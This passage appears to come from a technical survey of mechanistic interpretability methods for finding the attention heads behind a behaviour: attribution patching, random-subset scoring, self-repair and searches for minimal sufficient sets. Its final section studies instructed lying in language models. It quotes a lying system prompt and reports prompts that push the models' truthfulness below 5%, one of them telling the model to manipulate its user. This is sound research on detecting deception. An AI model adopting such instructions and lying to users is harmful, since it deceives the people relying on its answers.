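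Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of the problem. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single prompt pair, but leave out the layer-blocking step for attention when using a larger set of prompts. They then patch the top-ranked heads exactly, in order. This removes heads with inflated estimates, but it doesn't find heads that were wrongly ranked too low to be patched. To bound the effects they missed, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given component.

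Two later studies looked for the source of the remaining error. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested layer normalisation, an obvious candidate because it rescales the whole residual stream. Attribution patching of the residual stream was no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 Small trained to work without layer normalisation than in the original.

 

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. With $\delta = z^{\text{src}} - z^{\text{tgt}}$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, the largest term that the linear estimate omits is

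$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

The effect of adding this term varied by task and model. Error was measured on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. For name completion in Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. For factual recall in the same model, the error was 53.2% without correction and 48.7% with five steps. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error on name completion.

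Such errors can change which heads make the list. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest true effect on name completion. Attribution patching understated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. However, each correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, and patching a head exactly takes only one forward pass, so there is little reason to use the correction for scoring heads.

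Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the extra computation for exact patches instead. If the estimate for a head tends to be wrong in the same direction across prompts, its average error can be measured with exact patches on a few prompts and subtracted from the estimates on the others. On factual recall, this reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but on name completion in one of them it increased the error by 52%. Where the correction helped, it saved computation overall only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. With 50 questions, attribution patching followed by exact patches of the top few hundred heads is still the better plan. Patching 300 heads would take 15,000 runs, fewer than the five-layer sweep, and attribution patching would already have covered every layer.

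### Scoring heads from random subsets

Exact runs can also score many heads at once. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablate a random subset of heads, measure the model's accuracy on a task, and repeat this with about 100 to 200 different subsets. They then fit a linear model that explains the accuracies by which heads were missing. With $N$ heads and $M$ subsets, they write

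$$y = \Phi x + \epsilon$$

Here $y$ holds the $M$ accuracies, and $\Phi$ is an $M \times N$ table with a 1 wherever a subset includes a head and a 0 elsewhere. The unknown $x$ holds the effect of ablating each head, and $\epsilon$ is noise. There are far more heads than measurements, so ordinary regression has no unique solution. The Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, favours solutions in which most effects are exactly zero:

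$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M} \left\| y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x) \right\|_2^2 + \lambda \|x\|_1$$

where $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The heads with the most negative coefficients are those whose removal hurts most. The method works best when every head appears in about the same number of subsets.

It rests on two assumptions. Only a few heads, $k$ of them, matter much for the task, and the effect of removing several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Under these conditions the number of measurements needs to grow only in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$, not $N$. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B were:

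| Search | Accuracy measurements | Drop after ablating the top five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Five full sweeps, removing the worst head each time | 5,120 | 55.4 points |
| One full sweep | 1,024 | 47.9 points |
| Random subsets, balanced | 100 | 48.4 points |

This is the reduction of up to 50 times that Bair and colleagues report. Each measurement used 100 problems, so even the smallest search required the model to generate 10,000 answers.

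The list is less stable than the drop suggests. With 100 measurements, the method recovered on average only a third of the top five heads from the full sweep, and with 300, about half. Together, heads 16.21 and 15.13 accounted for a 35-point drop, and the other three mattered much less. The heads were necessary but not sufficient, since a model that kept its task heads but lost most of the others performed poorly in preliminary tests.

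Zeroing heads also identifies some that aren't specific to the task. Ablating head 1.29 in the same model lowered mathematics accuracy by 81 points and general benchmark scores by 38, and often left the model repeating itself. Bair and colleagues filtered such heads out. Patching would avoid most of them, since it doesn't select heads that do the same work under both prompts.

The regression carries over to patching if a 1 in $\Phi$ means "patched" and $y$ holds the recovery, but AND and OR pairs violate its additivity assumption. Suppose each run patches every head independently with probability $p$. Ignoring the penalty, the expected coefficient of A is the average recovery with A patched minus the average without. This is $p$ for an AND pair, since patching A helps only when B is patched too, and $1-p$ for an OR pair, since patching A helps only when B is not patched. The coefficient therefore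 approaches the single-head score when $p$ is small and the leave-one-out score when $p$ is large. At $p = 0.5$, it is 0.5 for each head in both pairs. Random subsets of moderate size can reveal heads that one of the exact sweeps would miss, although the interactions add noise and may require more runs.

Grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values, also affects how to read these scores. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so each set serves four heads. Bair and colleagues sometimes found several of their top heads in one group, and suggest that these heads draw on the same information in parallel. Such heads may well behave as OR pairs, so a low leave-one-out score for one of them is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

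### When later layers compensate

Later parts of the model can also partly undo the effect of changing one head. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer, and later MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

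Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They compare the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the part of its output that reaches the logits without passing through later layers:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{DE}$$

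If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from other heads. Normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, and removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, which scales up every remaining contribution. If the right token's logit is 15 and this scaling adds 2%, it restores 0.3, enough to hide more than half of a loss of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Scaling affects the logit difference less, because a difference of 3 gains only 0.06 from the same 2%, and scaling alone can't change its sign.

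Self-repair distorts a ranking because it affects some heads more than others. If later layers restore 70% of a head's contribution of 1.0, its measured effect is 0.3, and it ranks below an unrepaired head that contributes 0.5. The heads with the largest effects usually still stand out, since a few heads tend to have far larger effects than the rest. The risk is greatest near the cut-off, where a moderate error can change whether a head is selected.

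The leave-one-out score blocks some of this compensation. A backup head among the candidates keeps its stored source activation, which comes from a run in which the main head was working, so it can't increase its contribution when the main head is left out. The MLPs can still compensate, and so can backup heads outside the candidate set, which is another drawback of restricting the search to a few layers. A quick check for late heads is to compare the score with the direct effect. If the direct effect is large and the score is small, the model may be compensating for the head. Early heads need a different check because they act mostly through later layers, so their direct effect is small anyway.

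## From a ranking to a small sufficient set

The heads at the top of a ranking may not work well together. Two of them may carry the same signal, so the second adds nothing, while a head further down may supply what both lack. An invented model with four heads shows most of what can go wrong. Patching A or B closes half the gap between target and source behaviour, and patching both closes no more than that. Patching C closes another 0.3, and patching D moves the answer the wrong way by 0.1. The recovery from patching a set $S$ is then

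$$R(S) = 0.5\,[A \text{ or } B \in S] + 0.3\,[C \in S] - 0.1\,[D \in S]$$

where each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if not. Suppose a set has to reach 0.75. The two scores from the last section, with all four heads as candidates, are:

| Head | Single-head score | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If we select the two best single heads, we get A and B, which together recover only 0.5. If we keep only the heads whose removal from the full set reduces recovery, we get C alone, which recovers 0.3. Neither rule selects A and C, which together recover 0.8.

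### Sufficient, minimal and smallest

Given a threshold $\tau$, a set of heads $S$ is sufficient if $R(S) \ge \tau$. A sufficient set $S$ is minimal if removing any one head makes it insufficient, meaning $R(S \setminus \{h\}) < \tau$ for each head $h$ in $S$. It is smallest if no sufficient set has fewer heads.

At $\tau = 0.75$, the example has three sufficient sets, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, each with a recovery of 0.8. The two pairs are both minimal and the smallest, but a minimal set is not always the smallest. If we added a fifth head that recovered 0.8 alone, that head would be the smallest set, and {A, C} would still be minimal. The result depends on the threshold as much as on the search. At 0.5, A alone is a minimal set, and at 0.85 no set is sufficient, so the size of a minimal set means little without its threshold.

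Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a weaker and a stricter grade of minimality. They study circuits that run with the rest of the network held at fixed values, but their definitions work for any pass-or-fail test. A quasi-minimal set needs only one member whose removal breaks it. {A, B, C} qualifies because removing C breaks it, although either A or B could be removed. A subset-minimal set breaks whenever one or more of its members are removed. They illustrate the difference with a toy network that combines the bits from its components by exclusive-or and should output $x_2$. Three of the components supply $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so removing either one makes the output wrong, but removing both leaves it correct. The three components are therefore minimal in the ordinary sense but not subset-minimal, since the one that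 supplies $x_2$ is enough by itself.

### Taking the top of the list

The simplest algorithm patches ever longer stretches of the ranking:

1. Rank the heads by single-head score.
2. Patch the top head, then the top two, the top three and so on.
3. Stop at the first $k$ whose recovery reaches the threshold.

In the example, the recoveries are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. The search stops at three heads and returns {A, B, C}, which is sufficient but includes a redundant head. Adding D lowers the recovery from 0.8 to 0.7, so patching more heads does not guarantee a stronger effect.

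*In-Context Fixation* reports such a curve for Pythia-1B, which has 128 heads. Its target prompts put eight examples with the same wrong label before a new item, and its source prompts put correctly labelled examples before the same item. The two kinds of prompt give the right label different probabilities, and recovery here is the share of that gap that patching closes.

| Heads patched | Recovery |
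|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 129.8% |

The top four heads are in three layers. Adding the second head raises recovery by 22.4 points, although no head recovers more than 16.7 points alone, and the paper describes the heads as combining super-additively. Measuring recovery in probability may explain much of this. In the paper's layer-patching experiment, the average probability was 0.048 in the target runs and 0.443 in the source runs. In that range, equal steps in log-odds produce increasingly large steps in probability. By a rough calculation from these averages, two heads that each recover 16.7% alone would recover about 50% together even if their effects on the log-odds only added up.

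In the last row, patching eight heads pushes the probability well past its source value, so the patched run no longer behaves like the source run. The set still meets a threshold of "at least 80%" recovery. A safer rule would also set an upper limit, or would prefer the set whose recovery is closest to 1.

The same study also includes a rare check on the top-$k$ shortcut. Pythia-1B has only 16 layers, so the researcher could patch the attention outputs of all 560 combinations of three layers. The best combination, layers 7, 8 and 11, recovered 125.4%, although layer 8 alone recovers less than 11%. The three layers with the largest separate effects, 7, 10 and 11, came second with 113.5%. The average combination recovered 18.0%. The shortcut therefore worked well here, even though it left out layer 8, which has a larger effect in combination than alone.

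### Adding and removing heads one at a time

Forward greedy search avoids redundant picks by scoring each head again after every choice:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each remaining head, and keep the one that gives the highest recovery.
3. Repeat until the set reaches the threshold or no addition helps.

In the example, A and B tie for first place. Suppose the search takes A first. Adding B then leaves recovery at 0.5, adding D lowers it to 0.4, and adding C raises it to 0.8. The search stops with {A, C}. If it had taken B first, it would have stopped with {B, C}.

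Building a set of $k$ heads from $n$ candidates takes $nk - k(k-1)/2$ tests. Choosing 16 heads from 320 therefore takes 5,000 tests. With 50 questions per test, that is 250,000 patched runs, about as many as one full sweep over the 5,120 heads of LLaMA-2-70b-chat.

Greedy search can miss AND pairs, just as the single-head score does. It can also leave a redundant head in the set, because heads added later may supply everything an earlier one did. Redundant heads are easy to fix by trying to remove each head at the end.

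Backward elimination works from the other side:

1. Start with a sufficient set, usually all the candidates.
2. Take the heads in some order, and remove a head if the set stays sufficient without it.
3. Repeat the pass until it removes nothing.

Elimination resembles the leave-one-out rule, which discards both A and B and leaves only C. But elimination discards one of the two first, then tests the other in its absence.

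In the example, the procedure can't start as written, because all four heads together recover 0.7, which is below the threshold. A program that doesn't handle this case would report that no sufficient set exists. Removing D raises recovery to 0.8, so we drop it first and continue with {A, B, C}. Testing A next leaves {B, C}, while testing B before A leaves {A, C}. The result depends on the order, and a reasonable choice is to test the heads with the lowest single-head scores first. AND pairs survive elimination because both members are present when the tests begin. One pass over 320 heads takes 320 tests, far fewer than greedy search.

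One pass is enough if adding members to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. The pass then returns a subset-minimal set. If it kept head $h$, the set without $h$ was insufficient at that point. The final set without $h$ is a subset of that set, so it and all its subsets are insufficient too.

Recovery from patching needn't be monotone. In the example, adding D to {A, B, C} breaks sufficiency. Suppose another head, E, only cancels the harm from D. If the pass tests E while D is still in the set, E has to stay. E becomes useless once D is removed, but only a second pass will remove it. Repeated passes always end in a minimal set, though the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of heads, and they can still miss cases like the two cancelling bits.

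Hadad and colleagues also give a way to prove that a sufficient set is as small as possible, again for monotone tests. They look for blocking sets, groups of components without which no sufficient set exists. The example is monotone once D is removed. Without C, the best recovery is 0.5, so {C} is a blocking set. Without A and B, it is 0.3, so {A, B} is another. Every sufficient set must contain at least one member of each, so it needs at least two heads, and {A, C} is as small as possible. Testing all single heads and pairs in a group of 46 takes 1,081 tests and gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest set, even when the set itself can't be found.

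### Learned gates

Instead of testing sets one by one, a researcher can give every head a dial and tune all the dials together. For patching, a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 would mix the two runs:

$$z_h \leftarrow z_h^{\text{tgt}} + g_h \left(z_h^{\text{src}} - z_h^{\text{tgt}}\right)$$

The researcher then keeps the model's weights frozen and uses gradient ascent to find the gate values that maximise $R(g) - \lambda \sum_h g_h$, where the second term penalises open gates. No set of full patches can reproduce a run with half-open gates, so the researcher rounds each gate to 0 or 1 and tests the resulting set with an ordinary patch.

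In the example, we can write "A or B" smoothly as $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, where the lowercase letters are the gates, and set $\lambda = 0.1$. The gradient is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ for C and $-0.1 - 0.1 = -0.2$ for D, so C opens fully and D closes. For A it is $0.5(1-b) - 0.1$, which is positive when $b$ is below 0.8 and negative when $b$ is above 0.8. The same holds for B with the letters exchanged. Whichever of these two gates becomes larger eventually closes the other, so the random starting values determine whether the result is {A, C} or {B, C}.

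An early method of this kind came from Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. They multiplied an activation vector $h$ by a learned factor, without any source run:

$$\tilde{h} = h\,(1 + \beta\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learned number for one location, and $\beta$ sets the direction. Their objective had three parts. The intervention should favour the right answer at $\beta = 1$ and the wrong one at $\beta = -1$, it should leave the rest of the output distribution unchanged, and it should use few locations, which a penalty on $\sum |\alpha|$ encourages. Without the second part, any gradient search might improve its score by damaging the model.

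Their locations were whole attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual streams in GPT-2 models, so the method didn't choose single heads. Their comparison between scaling activations and adding free vectors is still useful. With one location per layer and token in GPT-2 XL and a 19-token prompt, scaling needs 912 numbers, while adding a free vector at each location needs 1,459,200. The free vectors generally did better on the training prompts but often lost much of that advantage on test prompts, which suggests that it is more important to check the result on fresh questions when a search has more freedom.

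Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, put one gate on every head. Their gate $G_h$ multiplies the head's output, so closing it removes the head instead of patching it. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term trains the gated model to predict the right text $y$ after prompt $x$. The second, in which $\sigma^{-1}$ is a clipped inverse sigmoid, gently pushes gates open when $\lambda$ is positive and shut when it is negative. They first fit the gates without any push, then fit them once in each direction, starting from the result of the first fit. Heads that stay open under both pushes are facilitating, those that stay shut under both are interfering, and those that follow the push are irrelevant. In the example, if we treat patching a head as equivalent to keeping it, C would be facilitating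 and D interfering. One of A and B would be facilitating and the other irrelevant, but which is which would vary between fits.

Fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters and needs no paired prompts. But like other ablation methods, it also finds heads that would do the same work in either behavioural mode. Nam and colleagues therefore add a contrastive version, which fits one set of gates to preserve performance on one kind of prompt and destroy it on another. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they fitted gates to preserve performance either when written instructions set the task or when worked examples did, using five word tasks, and tested on a sixth. For turning singular nouns into plurals, gates fitted to preserve performance on examples lowered accuracy on them from 98% to 92%, and lowered accuracy on instructions from 98% to 0%. Gates fitted to preserve performance on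 instructions were much less selective. They lowered accuracy on examples to 0%, as intended, but also lowered accuracy on instructions from 98% to 21%.

### Sets that tolerate losses

A minimal set has no spare parts, so it hides exactly the redundancy that A and B illustrate. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, define a set in which any $K$ members are enough. Let $M$ be the full set of heads, $B$ a baseline with the important layers removed, and $\mathcal{S}$ a performance score. The threshold lies a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way from the baseline to the full model:

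$$U = \mathcal{S}(B) + \epsilon\left(\mathcal{S}(M) - \mathcal{S}(B)\right)$$

They then look for the smallest set $H$ such that, for every choice of $K$ heads $H' \subseteq H$,

$$\mathcal{S}\left((M \setminus H) \cup H'\right) \ge U$$

This inequality alone barely constrains $H$. If $H$ has exactly $K$ members, the only choice of $H'$ is $H$ itself, which gives back the full model, so any $K$ heads satisfy it. The definition also needs the other listed property, that the heads outside $H$ achieve little alone.

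The heads outside $H$ also stay active throughout, so this is a different kind of sufficiency. Consider the earlier example without D, where "active" now means patched and $K = 1$. The set {A, B} meets the conditions, because C alone recovers 0.3 and adding either A or B brings it to 0.8. But {C} also meets them, because A and B together recover 0.5 and adding C brings them to 0.8. The method chooses {C} because it is smaller, even though patching C alone falls far short of the threshold. Such a set restores the behaviour with the help of the active heads outside it, so a researcher who wants to switch a mode by patching still has to test the set by patching it alone.

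Their search first ablates sliding windows of layers and keeps the heads of the most sensitive layers as candidates. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw random subsets, at first half the size of the candidate set, and add each to the baseline.
2. Find the subset with the worst performance.
3. If it falls below the threshold, discard all its heads. Otherwise halve the subset size, down to $K$ at the lowest.

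Discarding a whole failed subset is fast, but it also throws out any head that would have helped in other company.

Chowdhary and colleagues ran this on Gemma-9B with $K = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$. For checking sums, removing the sensitive layers lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.55, so a set of heads only had to raise it to about 0.66. The score was the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's final-layer vectors. A high score shows that right and wrong sums remain distinguishable inside the model, but not that the model answers correctly.

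### Why the search can't be exhaustive

Each head is either in the set or out, so 320 heads have $2^{320}$ subsets, about $2 \times 10^{96}$. Limiting the size of the set helps only for the smallest sizes. There are 51,040 pairs, 5.4 million triples and 27 billion sets of five, and each needs a run on every question. If recovery could vary arbitrarily from one subset to another, there would be no shortcut, because the only sufficient set might be the last one tested.

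The search remains hard when the function is a neural network rather than an arbitrary function. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves this even for plain multilayer perceptrons. One problem it studies is almost exactly the search in this section: given one source input, a list of target inputs and a number $k$, find at most $k$ neurons whose source activations make the network give the source's output on every target. This problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP.

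Under standard assumptions, the difficulty remains even when the set is small or the network is shallow. No efficient method can guarantee finding a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size.

These are worst-case results about neurons, not attention heads. A trained model could be easier to search than the networks in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the mixed record of existing search methods is evidence against it.

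A quasi-minimal set, however, is easy to find by binary search. The search takes the candidates in any order, checks that all of them together are sufficient, and then patches the first half. If that is enough, it tries the first quarter, and if not, the first three quarters. After about nine tests for 320 heads, it finds a point where adding one more head turns failure into success. That head is the known breaking point, but any number of the heads before it may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that common search methods, which remove one component at a time, succeed mainly at this easier problem. That would explain why those methods often return components that the behaviour doesn't need.

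### More than one right answer

{A, C} and {B, C} are equally good in every respect, so no amount of extra data will separate them. Nam and colleagues looked for this situation in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, fitting their gates ten times for each task from different random seeds. The ranges below cover the four models, and a head counts as facilitating if its score is at least 0.5.

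| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% of heads | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

For syntax, hardly any head is indispensable, and most heads can be part of some solution. The mathematics fits agree much more on which heads to use. Some of the variation may be noise in the fitting, and requiring a head to appear in all ten fits is strict, since a single stray fit rules it out. Even so, a single fit on the syntax task would be very misleading about which heads matter. Chowdhary and colleagues also found different heads in different trials of their search and suspect that several equivalent circuits exist.

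A search should therefore run several times, with different orders or random seeds, and the report should state how often each head recurs. To find heads that can replace each other, a substitution test removes each head in turn from the finished set and tries every outside head in its place. Taking A out of {A, C} lowers recovery to 0.3, and only B brings it back to 0.8, so B is a stand-in for A. For a set of 16 heads chosen from 320, trying every swap takes 4,864 tests.

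Gandikota and colleagues found a large gap of this kind between the heads that can change an answer and the heads that support it. Their panel-reading task asks the model for the letter inside a named shape, such as a star. Copying the outputs of 16 heads at the word "star" usually redirects the model to another panel. But when they stopped those 16 heads and two related ones from reading the image at that word, the model still answered correctly 84.9% of the time. Stopping every head from doing so lowered accuracy to 40.4%, so evidently many heads outside the small set also read the needed information from the image.

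### Three sets of questions

Every algorithm here selects heads using noisy scores, so the scores of the selected heads tend to overstate their effects. If 320 heads had no effect and each score had a standard error of 0.03, the highest score would still average nearly 0.09. Greedy search makes thousands of such comparisons, and stopping at the first set to cross a threshold favours sets that crossed it by luck. The remedy is to use separate sets of questions for finding heads, choosing how many to keep, and reporting the effect.

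Gandikota and colleagues provide a good model:

1. On 200 discovery pairs of runs, they patched each of the 1,152 heads alone and ranked them by the change in the logit difference.
2. On 100 validation pairs, they patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads. A rule fixed in advance chose the smallest number that moved the answer as predicted in at least 80% of cases, or the best number if none did.
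3. On 500 held-out pairs, they ran the chosen set once, next to equally many random heads from the same layers.

Patching the 16 heads moved the answer in 85.9% of the held-out cases, with a 95% interval of ±2.4 points, while patching random heads moved it in at most 0.1%. Two other patches show how much choosing the set size on validation data inflated the validation score. Eight heads chosen for their queries scored 83.5% in validation and 81.0% on held-out pairs, and eight chosen for their keys scored 85.0% and 83.1%. These drops are small and within the margin of error because the rule chose among only a handful of sizes. A search that picks heads individually on the validation questions could overfit far more.

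The validation curves also showed a real case like head D, since adding heads beyond eight made the query patch worse. Because the set sizes doubled at each step, the study shows that 16 heads are sufficient and the top eight are not, but it doesn't show whether ten would be enough or whether some of the 16 are unnecessary. Backward elimination on the discovery pairs, before the final test, would show this with little extra computation.

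The held-out questions should differ from the others in the ways the claim is meant to generalise. *In-Context Fixation* tested its three layers by cross-validation over 20 random seeds and found an average recovery of 102.9% on the held-out seeds. One of the four folds shared seeds with the earlier search through 560 combinations, and the other three gave 95.3%, 95.3% and 104.1%. But each seed only reshuffled the same eight examples, so the test shows that the result holds when the examples are reordered, not when the examples or their wording change. For honest and lying prompts, the equivalent mistake would be to test on new statements while keeping the one lying instruction used to select the heads.

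## Two studies in full: instructed lying and yielding to a hint

Campbell and colleagues' 2023 study of instructed lying is an early example of a search for the heads behind a whole way of answering. *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a study of models that yield to hints, came out in October 2026 and includes checks that the earlier study lacks.

### Getting a model to lie

Campbell and colleagues drew their statements from Azaria and Mitchell's six-topic collection. Each prompt combined a system prompt, a question about whether the statement was true, and the opening words of the model's reply. The main lying prompt begins "You are an incorrect, lying, and deceitful artificial intelligence" and instructs the model to answer with the opposite of what it knows.

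When the researchers didn't supply the opening words of its reply, the model seemed to lie about true statements much more reliably than about false ones. It began its lies about true statements with "False!" but tended to begin its lies about false statements with filler, such as "That's simple! Of course the statement is true". The researchers missed these later lies when they read only the next token, so they wrote an opening such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely" into the reply.

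The best lying prompts then brought accuracy below 5%, while the best honest prompts kept it above 95%. A model answering at random would score about 50%, so accuracy this low means the model still works out the right answer and then gives the other one. The same prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the model.

### From probes to 46 heads

To find out where to look, the researchers trained a linear probe on every head. Each probe was a logistic regression, a simple classifier that predicted from the head's $z$ at the last token whether the statement was true. They trained probes on honest runs and tested them on lying runs, and vice versa. In the early and middle layers, some probes transferred with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell to as little as 10%. A probe with 10% accuracy still separates true statements from false ones,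 but with the labels swapped. The model therefore seems to estimate the truth in much the same way under both prompts and, when it lies, to reverse the result around layers 19 to 23.

Because probes show only correlation, the researchers next patched all the heads in five adjacent layers at once, over the last 25 tokens, and moved this window through the model. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the accuracy of the lying run from about 2% to 63%. Separately, they erased linearly readable information about truth from five layers at a time, and the damage was greatest for layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. Attention layers before the 40th add almost nothing to the two logits directly, so the heads in layers 19 to 23 must affect them through later layers.

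The researchers then ran their leave-one-out search over the 320 heads in these five layers, using 50 statements about scientific facts. Leaving out most heads changed nothing, but leaving out any one of 46 heads (14%) lowered accuracy. Patching only those 46 gave 83% accuracy on the whole set of scientific facts, about 20 points more than patching all 320. Leaving out certain other heads raised accuracy, so Campbell and colleagues suspect that some of them work against the honest answer, like head D in the earlier example.

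### How well the heads transfer

The researchers then used the same 46 heads on the other topics without a new search. With the two prompts from the search, accuracy was as follows:

| Topic | Honest run | Lying run | Lying run with honest outputs | Honest run with lying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 9.3% |
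| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 35.4% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 40.0% |

On inventions, patching in honest outputs closed only a third of the gap, and the patched model still got most statements wrong. Middle values such as 46.0% accuracy are hard to interpret, because the model could be telling the truth on about half of the statements or giving nearly the same answer to all of them. The researchers split accuracy by label when they tested prompts, but not for the patched runs.

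The topic only partly explains the weak cells. With the system prompt "You are to answer the following questions in a lying manner" and a different opening to the reply, the patched model reached 89.0% on inventions and 91.4% on chemical elements, where the honest run reached 89.2%.

The effect of patching depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Three of the lying prompts are almost identical, except that they ask for answers in a "deceptive", "lying" or "inaccurate" manner. With the original reply opening, each brought accuracy on scientific facts below 10%. Patching the same heads raised it to 88.7% for "deceptive" and 88.1% for "lying", but only to 44.0% for "inaccurate", although all three prompts call for the same answers.

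The effect of the reverse patch also varied. On statements about companies, honest outputs fully restored accuracy in the run with the "lying manner" prompt (98.4%), but lying outputs lowered accuracy in the honest run only to 79.1%. With a prompt that told the model to manipulate its user, honest outputs raised accuracy only to 60.5%, while lying outputs lowered it to 3.9%. Under the first prompt, lying seems to require signals from outside the 46 heads. Under the second, these heads are nearly enough to make the model lie, and other parts of the model can keep it lying without them.

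The number of patched tokens mattered as much as the wording. Accuracy on scientific facts was 8.8% with only the last token patched, 35.2% with the last 5 or 10, 70.4% with 15, 81.1% with 20 and 83.0% with 25. Patching 30 tokens added nothing more. By a rough count, the opening of the reply takes up the last 12 tokens, so the jump between 10 and 15 comes where the patch first reaches the tokens that close the user's message.

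### What the search could have missed

With 50 statements, the smallest change the search can detect is one answer, or 2 percentage points. A head that shifts the logit difference on every statement without changing an answer scores zero. But a changed answer on one borderline statement is enough to put a head on the list, and Campbell and colleagues didn't repeat the search on a second batch.

There is no evidence that the set of 46 heads is minimal. The researchers kept every head whose omission lowered accuracy. They did not try removing heads from the set or plot accuracy against the number of heads, so a much smaller set might work just as well.

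The 50 search statements also seem to be part of the final test on scientific facts. The reported percentages fit a set of 159 statements, so the search statements would make up almost a third of it. The other five topics contain none of them, so they are better evidence.

The largest gap is the lack of a control that patches randomly chosen heads. The moving window of five layers shows that location matters, but not that these 46 heads matter more than another 46 from the same layers. A random set of 46 heads from those layers would include about seven of the selected ones. Patching a few such sets would have shown how much the result depends on which heads were selected.

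### Later work on lying

Yang and colleagues included this control in October 2026. They patched lying activations into honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and patching random heads had almost no effect. They used 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each and patched every head in the model one at a time, so they did not have to choose layers first. The strongest heads were in layers 13 to 15 of 32. They then patched up to 30 of the top heads together. They measured the effect as the change in the logit difference divided by the logit difference before the patch. A value of 1 therefore means that the model no longer prefers the right answer, but it doesn't mean that the model lies as firmly as in the lying run.

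Yang and colleagues also connected the heads to the reversal seen in the earlier probes. At each layer, they took the direction between the average activations for true and false statements and compared it between honest and lying runs. The two directions are nearly parallel at first, begin to separate at about layer 9, and are almost opposite in the late layers. As they patched more of the top heads from lying into honest runs, this rotation and the change in the answers grew together. They conclude only that the two have a common cause, not that the rotation produces the lie.

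Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, zeroed heads in the same model instead of patching them. They chose the heads by forward greedy search, at each step adding the one that most reduced lying when zeroed. They used questions that the model rarely got wrong when asked plainly and almost always got wrong when told to lie. With 12 of the 1,024 heads zeroed, the model told to lie gave wrong answers at about its ordinary error rate.

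Random damage is very unlikely to produce this result, because the model has to give the right answer again. The 12 heads are therefore necessary for the lie as a group, but they may not be specific to lying. If they pass on instructions in general, a model without them would also ignore the instruction to lie and just answer the question.

Huan and colleagues also blocked attention between groups of tokens to find where the model forms the lie. Much of the computation happens at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. Information about the subject of the question reaches these tokens at about layer 10, and information from the words that call for a lie reaches them at about layers 11 and 12. The result then moves to the final token at about layer 13. This fits the position results for the larger Llama model, where patching only the last token did very little. The MLPs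 at the template tokens also contribute, since zeroing them in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth.

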